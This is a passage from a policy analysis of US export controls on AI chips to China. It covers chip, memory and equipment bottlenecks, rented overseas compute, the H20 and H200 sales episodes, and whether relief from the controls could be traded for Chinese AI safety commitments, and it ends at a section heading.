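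Chinese chips are a better substitute for American ones in running models than in training them. Companies that run models care mostly about the cost of each answer, and Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by The Business Times say Chinese chipmakers are winning orders on price. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Paul Triolo, the consultant who commented earlier on the incident channel, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can do this.

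**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside a processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies dominate the market. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation the Koreans began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips.

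**Chipmaking equipment** includes the lithography machines that print circuits and the tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. ASML cannot sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which TSMC uses to make the most powerful AI chips. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, therefore cannot produce the most advanced chips, and it has been slow to expand.

China's progress in chipmaking equipment is hard to express as a single number, because a production line needs many kinds of machine and can stall for lack of one. SMIC's capacity is a rough measure. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's AI processors. If that is right, SMIC could make more processors than Huawei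 can equip with memory, although they would still be less powerful than Nvidia's.

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without importing them by **renting compute** in data centres abroad. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity being built in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, on contracts of five to seven years. Renting was legal at the time, even from data centres inside the United States. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

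The alternative to renting abroad is to use data centres in China. Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology. That spending guarantees customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors but does not make their chips faster.

### How the controls grew

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced the first set of controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise nearly as good.

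A year later, BIS replaced its test based on the speed of data exchange with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules also covered more equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese companies from buying through intermediaries. In December 2024, BIS tightened the equipment rules again in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) and restricted HBM, which Chinese chipmakers had been able to import until then.

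Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place", because it steadily restricted what China could buy in order to make the US lead as wide as possible. The Trump administration replaced it with a sliding scale that let China buy chips some way behind the best. Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested in November 2025 that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips once they were two, three or four steps down the company's range, perhaps in 12 to 24 months (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*).

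Until late 2026, the controls mainly restricted where chips went and hardly restricted who used them remotely. BIS changed this with a rule released on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Its main provision, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates the limit as about 760 H100 chips, a very small cluster.

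The rule also covers chips already installed, so operators that were serving Chinese customers above the limit must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with exceptions for some American buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

Another provision closed a gap in the rules on chips that Chinese companies design but foreign factories make. Factories could previously certify for themselves that such chips did not need a licence. After the change, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some Chinese phone makers, according to the Financial Times as cited by ChinaTalk. Some Chinese-branded chips are therefore not fully domestic substitutes for American ones, because they depend on foreign factories.

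The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app, and BIS will have to judge whether customers who claim the exemption are telling the truth. It also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

It is uncertain how strictly officials will enforce the rule. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for months of delay in restricting the company, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of the controls, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed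 executive. By about a week after the rule came out, Trump had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

### What happened when Washington allowed sales?

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 US export limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to allow sales if Nvidia paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Demand was high at first, and Nvidia ordered more H20s from TSMC.

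Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the policy on television on 15 July, after the administration decided to let sales resume but before the revenue deal. He said China was getting only America's "fourth best" chip, and that the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting. The word "addicted" recalled the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the drug trade.

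Three Chinese regulators looked for ways to steer companies away from Nvidia's H20, and state media called the chip unsafe and outdated. The government also told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese makers. Later in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. By November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's revenue from China had fallen to zero.

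By itself, this episode shows only that Beijing rejected a weak chip after an American official had insulted China. The H200 was a better test because it has more than six times the H20's processing power. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for the US government receiving 25 percent of the revenue. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these export licences with case-by-case review.

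Under the licence conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own users to stop prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. Each shipment had to go through independent testing in the United States before export.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* takes these figures from a congressional committee. The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but approved sales are not necessarily completed. In July, American officials called the number of Nvidia processors that had reached China "trivial".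 In November, Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it still had permission.

Asked why, Bessent pointed to a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese "as they try to build out their own chip stack" (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). He had reason to stress this because critics in Congress were accusing the administration of selling China too much. American procedures are also partly to blame. Nvidia said licensing took more than half a year and that approvals covered only limited volumes under strict conditions.

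But the main cause was probably the Chinese government. Hindustan Times reports that China had in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and that a large number of H200s were said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong. If so, buyers wanted the chips enough to bring them as far as Hong Kong.

Beijing gave up a considerable amount of computing power through this policy. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and ServerNews reports an IFP estimate that China has computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s. The chips that BIS approved would have raised that total by almost a fifth if Chinese companies had received them all. A B300 has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the approved chips also had more than twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, even at the top of IFP's range. Some of the approvals might not have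 led to orders, but a government willing to forgo even half of those chips must care a lot about its own chip industry.

### How much do Chinese companies want the compute?

While few H200s were entering China, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million of them in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that these chips would have added about as much computing power as China was then renting in total. The applications are the clearest evidence that Chinese companies still wanted H200s despite the shortage of orders in China, because they sought large numbers for sites where Beijing was not stopping them from using the chip.

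ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute already made up a fifth of China's total compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Most of the sites that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants are in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

IFP expected this dependence to grow. Before the November rule, it forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. ServerNews reports that, under this forecast, rented compute would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. About 65 percent of the total would still come from US-designed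 chips.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

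IFP's smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. Hindustan Times quotes IFP's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's current supply, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. But the 7 percent smuggled share forecast for 2027 is only about 600,000, and growth in the rest of the stock would not reduce the number of smuggled chips already in China. The two estimates probably count different things. Researchers also disagree about the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at only 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, and its author strongly doubted that this was accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

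The reaction to the November rule is better evidence of demand than these estimates. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would have to slow the training of its Hunyuan models. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already late with its GLM-5.5 model, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Companies sometimes exaggerate how much a regulation will hurt them, but Tencent had little to gain by telling investors that its models would be late.

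According to ChinaTalk's model, the rule could set back China's supply of compute for frontier training by about six months. The delay depends heavily on enforcement. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month for every extra tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops.

China's commerce ministry also objected, expressing strong dissatisfaction on 17 November and threatening countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

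These protests are weaker evidence than they seem. Chinese ministries condemn almost every new control, and this time they mainly objected to American interference in trade between China and other countries, which they would oppose for any product. A week later, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing "some patience" and still had many options. Beijing evidently disliked losing access to rented compute, but not enough to risk the trade truce immediately.

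### Why the companies and the state disagree

A company such as Moonshot needs to release good models soon, because it makes no profit and depends on new releases to attract investors. It has little reason to care whether the chips it uses are Chinese. Phelix Lee, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told The Business Times that most people would privately agree that access to Nvidia "would always be ideal".

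The Chinese government takes a longer view and has a doctrine of self-reliance to uphold. Every H200 that a Chinese data centre buys is a chip that Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might have sold. Chinese chipmakers lose revenue and also customers who would find faults in their products and write software for them. Many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, mainly because of its software. Lutnick said openly that the United States wanted to keep these developers dependent on American technology, so the danger was clear to Beijing.

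Equipment has nearly the opposite effect. A better lithography machine would help SMIC make more and better processors for Huawei. It might take business from Chinese toolmakers, who are also part of the plan for self-reliance, but the rest of the industry would gain. Imported HBM would similarly hurt CXMT but help Huawei finish more chips.

Renting compute abroad does less harm to Chinese chipmakers than importing Nvidia chips would. It gives AI companies the chips they need while leaving the market for data centres in China to domestic suppliers. This only partly protects Chinese chipmakers, because engineers who train models in Johor still use Nvidia's software. But Chinese leaders could have told Tencent and Alibaba to stop renting if they had wanted to end all reliance on American technology at once.

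The Institute for Progress argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that Beijing's fear is exaggerated, at least for now. It expects Huawei's production to fall well short of domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese ones. This is persuasive for 2026 but may be less so in a few years. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects about 70 percent by the end of the decade. Chinese officials may be protecting the market that Huawei will need when it can produce more. Both forecasts are about shares, though, and the domestic share would also rise if imports stopped.

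Security may have been another reason Beijing turned down the H20 and H200, since state media described the H20 as unsafe. But if officials mainly feared that Americans could spy on Chinese users or disable the chips, they should have worried even more about training models in foreign data centres run by other companies.

It is harder to rule out that Chinese officials refused older chips as a bargaining tactic, hoping that Washington would offer Blackwell ones. Bessent had given them some reason to wait. This would explain the refusals just as well as a wish to protect Huawei. Observers could tell which explanation was right only if the United States offered to sell Blackwell chips in China and Beijing had to accept or refuse them.

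### Which of the four would Beijing value most?

The ranking below is inferred from bottlenecks and past behaviour. The column for AI companies describes developers such as Moonshot, and Huawei would rank the items differently.

| Item | Rank for Beijing | Rank for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | 1 | 4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 | 3 |
| Rented compute abroad | 3 | 1 |
| Older AI chips, such as the H200 | 4 | 2 |

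Older chips' position at the bottom of Beijing's ranking is the best supported, because China has twice had the chance to buy them and discouraged or blocked purchases both times. The Chinese government may even see access to these chips as harmful, which would make V, the value of the benefit in the earlier formula, negative for the government even though it is large for Chinese companies.

Rented compute probably comes next. Beijing allowed it and complained when Washington restricted it. But Washington can cut it off at short notice, as it did in November, and a data centre in Malaysia remains foreign even if a Chinese company rents it for seven years. Rented compute is useful to the government mainly until domestic chips are good enough.

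No recent offer has tested how much China wants HBM or equipment, so the top two places are more speculative. HBM would help sooner because Huawei could use it immediately. But chipmakers use it up and would need a steady supply, so a later ban would hurt them about as much as the present one does. Equipment would take much longer to help, since chipmakers must install the machines and learn to use them, but it could then produce chips for many years. The machines need foreign spare parts and engineers, so China would still depend somewhat on its suppliers. A government that cared mainly about the next two years might put HBM first.

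China's newest obstacle, its shortage of high-bandwidth memory, could be temporary. If CXMT raised the usable share of its HBM3 from a fifth to near the level of its Korean competitors, imported memory would lose much of its value to China, and SMIC's lack of advanced machines would be the main limit on Chinese AI chips. But the United States has less reason to supply chipmaking equipment than chips or memory, because the equipment would help China make its own chips long after any agreement ended.

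## Could relief from export controls be exchanged for AI safety commitments?

The United States has eased or delayed export controls on China several times since 2025. In return it has obtained rare earths, a share of Nvidia's revenue and an easier path to a summit, but no published commitment on AI safety. A small exchange is still conceivable. For example, Chinese companies could rent American chips under short licences while China reported AI incidents and tested models before release. Anything bigger would depend on checks that nobody has built, and Beijing has already found it can win relief by restricting minerals.

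### The case for an exchange

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) opposes a trade he calls "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Few authors support exactly this trade. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, comes closest. After visiting China, he argued in the New York Times that the chip controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

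Mallaby explained his reasoning in a podcast debate with his colleague Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official (Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*). He thinks the United States had to choose in 2022 between keeping AI from China and keeping it from terrorists and rogue states, because China would not help police a technology that Washington was denying it. He wants the two countries to agree to limit powerful open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once users have downloaded them, and to supply AI to countries that accept the same rule. He calls this a carrot instead of a stick, but he doesn't specify which controls Washington would lift.

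Such a limit would be a major sacrifice for China, since open-weight models are its main source of influence in AI. China might therefore need a large inducement to accept it, and relief from export controls is what Chinese officials have requested most persistently.

Relief may also lose value if Washington waits. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives several reasons: smugglers get around the controls, developers learn to do more with less computing power, and American policy keeps changing. Chatham House doesn't recommend a trade, but someone who accepts its reasons could conclude that the United States should trade relief while China still wants it. The sliding-scale policy that Rhodium Group describes makes this more urgent, because if Washington permits better chips whenever Huawei improves, China will get some relief later without promising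 anything.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, rely on a threat instead. They think China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would stay in second place permanently, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual slowdown. Washington would refrain from throttling, and both countries would slow down. The threat could work without the United States handing over any chips, but it might provoke China to retaliate, for instance by restricting minerals.

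### The case against

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire makes the fullest case against an exchange. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argues that loosening the controls would give up the American advantage for a promise that Washington could not verify and Beijing would probably not keep. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their lead, and think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

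He would tighten the controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would comply because it feared detection.

McGuire does not show how he arrived at 18 to 24 months. ChinaTalk estimated that stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad could delay China's supply of compute for frontier training by about six months, so much of the extra lead would have to come from closing other loopholes. Chinese leaders might doubt that a country two years ahead would keep its side of a bargain. McGuire also does not discuss the minerals that China could withhold while the United States was tightening export controls.

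Sources disagree about whether relief is becoming more or less valuable to China. In the podcast, McGuire argues that the controls hurt more each year because each new frontier model needs more computing power. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough at home to train one in a reasonable time. Chatham House instead emphasises efficiency. They could both be right, because a company can serve ordinary customers with an efficient model and still lack the chips to train a frontier one. The alarm at Tencent and Moonshot over the November rule suggests that relief would be very valuable for at least the next year or two.

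Relief from export controls probably won't stay valuable indefinitely. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who reject any AI arms control, cite estimates that the American hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. That figure deserves some caution because they say an AI model largely wrote the passage it comes from.

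Their stronger argument is that AI is hard to inspect. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing visible to distinguish the two uses. They also expect courts to make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party excuses Chinese ones. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said much the same on Fox News in September: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)).

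Checking how China uses the chips would be hard too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls themselves provide no way to verify a buyer's conduct after a sale or to detect chips that pass through a third country. If China broke its promise, Washington could stop further shipments, but chips already delivered would keep working for years.

Some people who favour cooperation also oppose the trade, because it could lead China to treat safety measures as concessions. A government that expects something in return for testing its models has a reason to delay tests it would otherwise have required for its own protection. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". The Brookings article on urgent AI risks similarly recommends "parallel" action, in which each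 country adopts safeguards because it sees the danger, without demanding concessions in return. One of its two writers, Mark MacCarthy, does want looser export controls, but he supports them as better policy in their own right.

This objection is persuasive for measures China wants anyway, such as a warning line for accidents, but less so for a limit on open-weight models, which China has shown no sign of adopting without something in return.

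### Why relief might not seem like a favour

Chinese officials regard the export controls as an abuse, so they would see lifting them as correcting a wrong rather than giving a gift. The Associated Press reports that the Chinese government has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that AI safety could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times. An offer of chips in return for inspections would seem to confirm that warning.

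Relief from export controls also creates a dependence on American chips that Beijing has been trying to end. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese authorities see American chips as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time, and that they would accept weaker chips for a while to avoid it. Their treatment of the H200 fits this account.

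The American record gives Chinese officials little reason to trust a promise of lasting relief. Washington changed its policy on the H20 chip twice in 2025, then restricted rented computing in November 2026, during a trade truce. China's commerce ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two presidents, according to Hindustan Times. Since a single administration has changed course this often, Chinese officials have to expect that the next one might restore any controls that are lifted.

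Perhaps the biggest obstacle is that China has another way to get relief. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese restrictions on rare earths frightened Washington into a détente over technology. If so, Beijing does not need to offer safety commitments, which might slow its own AI companies.

### What has relief bought so far?

American officials froze new controls on technology exports in mid-2025 to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China*. Washington later allowed sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for a share of the revenue (Fortune (2025)), and then did the same for the H200. American companies were to pay that share, so China gave nothing for either decision. The Foundation for Defense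 of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the H200 decision a concession that set a bad precedent for later negotiations (FDD (2025)).

The clearest trade is the truce of October 2025. On 29 September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm in which they owned at least a 50% stake. On 9 October, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* describes this part of the deal as a direct exchange.

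The table shows the main terms, from Braumiller Law Group's *Trade Alert President Trump Signed An Executive Order* and Mondaq's *United States And China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal*.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the October rare-earth controls and issues general licences for minerals under older ones |
| Tariffs | Cuts the fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 percent and keeps higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended | Suspends tariffs announced since March 2025 |
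| Shipping | Suspends fees on Chinese ships | Suspends its retaliatory fees |
| Farm goods | No commitment | Buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans in late 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 |
| Drug ingredients | No commitment | Stops shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America |
| Chip industry | No commitment | Ends investigations of American chip companies |

None of these terms concerns AI safety. The export relief was also narrow, because the United States gave up a month-old rule and kept the chip controls it had built since 2022.

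The fentanyl terms come closest to a safety commitment. China agreed to police its companies' dangerous exports, and the United States cut a tariff it had imposed over the same problem. A promise to withhold AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon would be similar in form. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, customs officers cannot seize it as they could a drum of chemicals.

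The truce also shows how hard it is to keep even simple terms on track. By September 2026, American officials were complaining that China's farm purchases were $17 billion behind schedule, according to Bloomberg, cited in Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. On the American side, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, so Washington could no longer offer relief from them (Head Topics' *China Suspends Additional US Tariffs for Two Months*). The two governments would argue even more over whether a company tested a model properly, because that is harder to measure than soybean purchases.

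On 24 September 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months longer than planned. American negotiators had considered an extension of three to six months, and China wanted a longer one. The two governments also agreed to their AI dialogue and incident channel that month, but neither publicly linked them to the truce.

In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025. In a separate decision on 24 November 2026, eight days after Washington released its rule on rented computing, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licences and that China still bans sales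 to the American military.

China gave up an easy way to retaliate, since the US Geological Survey estimates that it produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Trading safety commitments for chips would link two subjects that China is choosing, for now, to keep apart.

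### A package in three stages

The package below illustrates what the two governments could agree to if they tried anyway. It uses rented computing because Washington can cut off access, and because Beijing let Chinese companies rent even while discouraging them from buying H200 chips. The reporting, testing and release rules would also apply to American developers.

| Stage | United States gives | China gives |
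|---|---|---|
| Standstill (six months) | Licences for Chinese companies to keep the capacity they already rent in listed foreign data centres | A law requiring those companies to report serious AI incidents, and prompt warnings to Washington |
| Testing (one year) | Licences for some additional capacity | Agreed tests for hacking and biological dangers before each release |
| Release limits (two years) | Licences for newer chips in the same data centres | A delay for any model that fails, until its developer fixes the problem |

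#### Standstill

Operators would register each chip's owner and location, and record how much computing each Chinese customer used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this kind of registration as one of its measures. American officials could then confirm that the chips had not been moved, but not what customers did with them. China could easily check that the United States was keeping its promise, because Chinese companies would notice if the data centres stopped serving them.

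Incident reports are much harder to check. If Beijing reported no incidents, Washington could not tell whether any had happened unless one reached foreign networks. China has already accepted an incident channel without a reward, so the United States should offer very little export-control relief for this stage. The new element would be the domestic reporting law. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need such a law before a channel could work.

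Either side could leave at the end of the six months. China would then lose the rented computing, which would hurt companies in the middle of training a model most, and the United States would lose the reports and some influence over Chinese companies' choices. Washington could promise 90 days' notice to make sudden withdrawal less of a threat.

Washington would risk much less by giving that notice than by delivering chips. If chips stay useful for five years and China broke its promise on the first day, it would get up to 60 months of computing from delivered chips but only three months from rented ones. Renting is only a partial safeguard, though, because the customer keeps any model it trained before the operator switched off the chips.

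#### Testing

This stage could build on rules China already has. According to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass security assessments before launch, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory during training. The Korea Times, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release in the past year. A testing requirement would therefore change what some companies do.

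Open weights would make China's promise unusually easy to check. CAISI, the American testing body, could download a Chinese model after release and repeat the tests, as it already does with some. But if a company had cheated, the dangerous model would already be public. The best American models are closed, so China would need supervised access to check American results, or would have to trust a summary.

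The rules would also have to cover every model a participating company trained, in any country. Most of China's large training clusters are at home, so a company could otherwise do harmless work under monitoring in Malaysia and train a more dangerous model in China.

Leaving would hurt China more at this stage, because its companies would have planned around the extra capacity. The United States would lose its early view of Chinese models, and China would keep whatever it had trained with the extra chips.

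The licence terms would need care because they could run into a problem similar to that of the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, strict enforcement of that rule would probably block most exports, while loose enforcement would leave the security concerns unresolved.

#### Release limits

Here the United States would have to know that a model was dangerous before anyone published it. Rival governments would struggle to find an inspector they both trusted with secrets about unpublished models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to chips that could confirm compliance without revealing how a developer trained its model. The mechanism is still a proposal, and Chinese officials who distrusted the H20 would probably not welcome an American device that monitors their companies' work. Jeffrey Ding of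 George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from data that matters for developing AI.

A Chinese company that delayed a release could lose months of sales, so Beijing would be tempted to leave the agreement whenever a valuable model failed its tests. If it left after a year, China would have had a year of better chips and would keep the models trained on them. The United States could then lose more than the promise was worth. If the offer included enough newer chips, it would also start to become power sharing. Neither government seems likely to reach this stage without several years of success at the earlier ones.

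Beijing would also object to the package as a whole, because the standstill only restores something Washington took away on 16 November. Dennis and colleagues warned about this kind of coercion. China did accept a similar arrangement in 2025, but what it gave up in return was a new restriction of its own.

### Could they agree before the new Congress meets?

Trump could probably approve the first two stages himself, since his Commerce Department issues the licences. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Even before the election, members of Congress were using the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive to promote three bills restricting technology exports to China (The Business Times' *AI chips, rare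 earths and trade* (2026)). Another bill, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, which one analyst called a "pretty big red line" for China.

Trump could veto such bills, but Chinese officials would have to consider what happens after he leaves office. They also face a divided administration. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which Bessent has publicly criticised, would have to issue the licences. Guo said that Beijing doesn't really know whom to talk to, and that the chance of AI safety talks has probably narrowed.

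Both presidents still have reasons to want some kind of deal. Trump has delayed tougher chip limits and suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027. They are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*), less than four weeks before the truce expires. But on 25 November, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which is likely to take up much of the time they have.

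A full exchange in Miami is therefore very unlikely. The presidents could more easily extend the truce and ask officials to discuss licences for rented computing. Operators need those licences by 17 February 2027 to keep serving large Chinese customers, so the Commerce Department will soon have to decide which to grant. It could test a reporting condition on a few licences.

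## Would a seat in standards bodies and safety-institute networks attract China?

China already belongs to the bodies that write the main international AI standards, so nobody can offer it a seat there. Other governments could still support Chinese candidates for leadership posts or agree to accept Chinese test results, but the United States cannot secure those posts on its own and seems unlikely to want to accept the test results. The international network of AI safety institutes has never included China. Beijing would probably value an invitation to join enough to make a modest commitment in return, but no more.

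### How do countries agree on AI standards?

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as one for how a company should assess an AI system's risks. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's industrial standards. They share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 deals with AI. According to ISO, SC 42 leads JTC 1's AI programme and advises other committees that develop AI applications.

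The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, one for each country. A member proposes a standard, and if enough others support it and offer experts, a working group led by a convenor drafts the text. Members comment on the drafts before they vote. ISO normally requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A country with many experts can therefore shape a draft, but it cannot force a standard through or block one alone. In October 2024, the committee supported giving one standard nine more months even though Britain objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

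The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes communications standards. Governments and companies draft these standards together in study groups, and each country decides whether to make them compulsory. The ITU's AI work includes an initiative on trust and identity for AI agents. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) quotes the initiative's co-chair, Debora Comparin, who sees room for Chinese, American and European firms to agree on rules that let agents from different companies work together.

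### What has China led, and why does it care?

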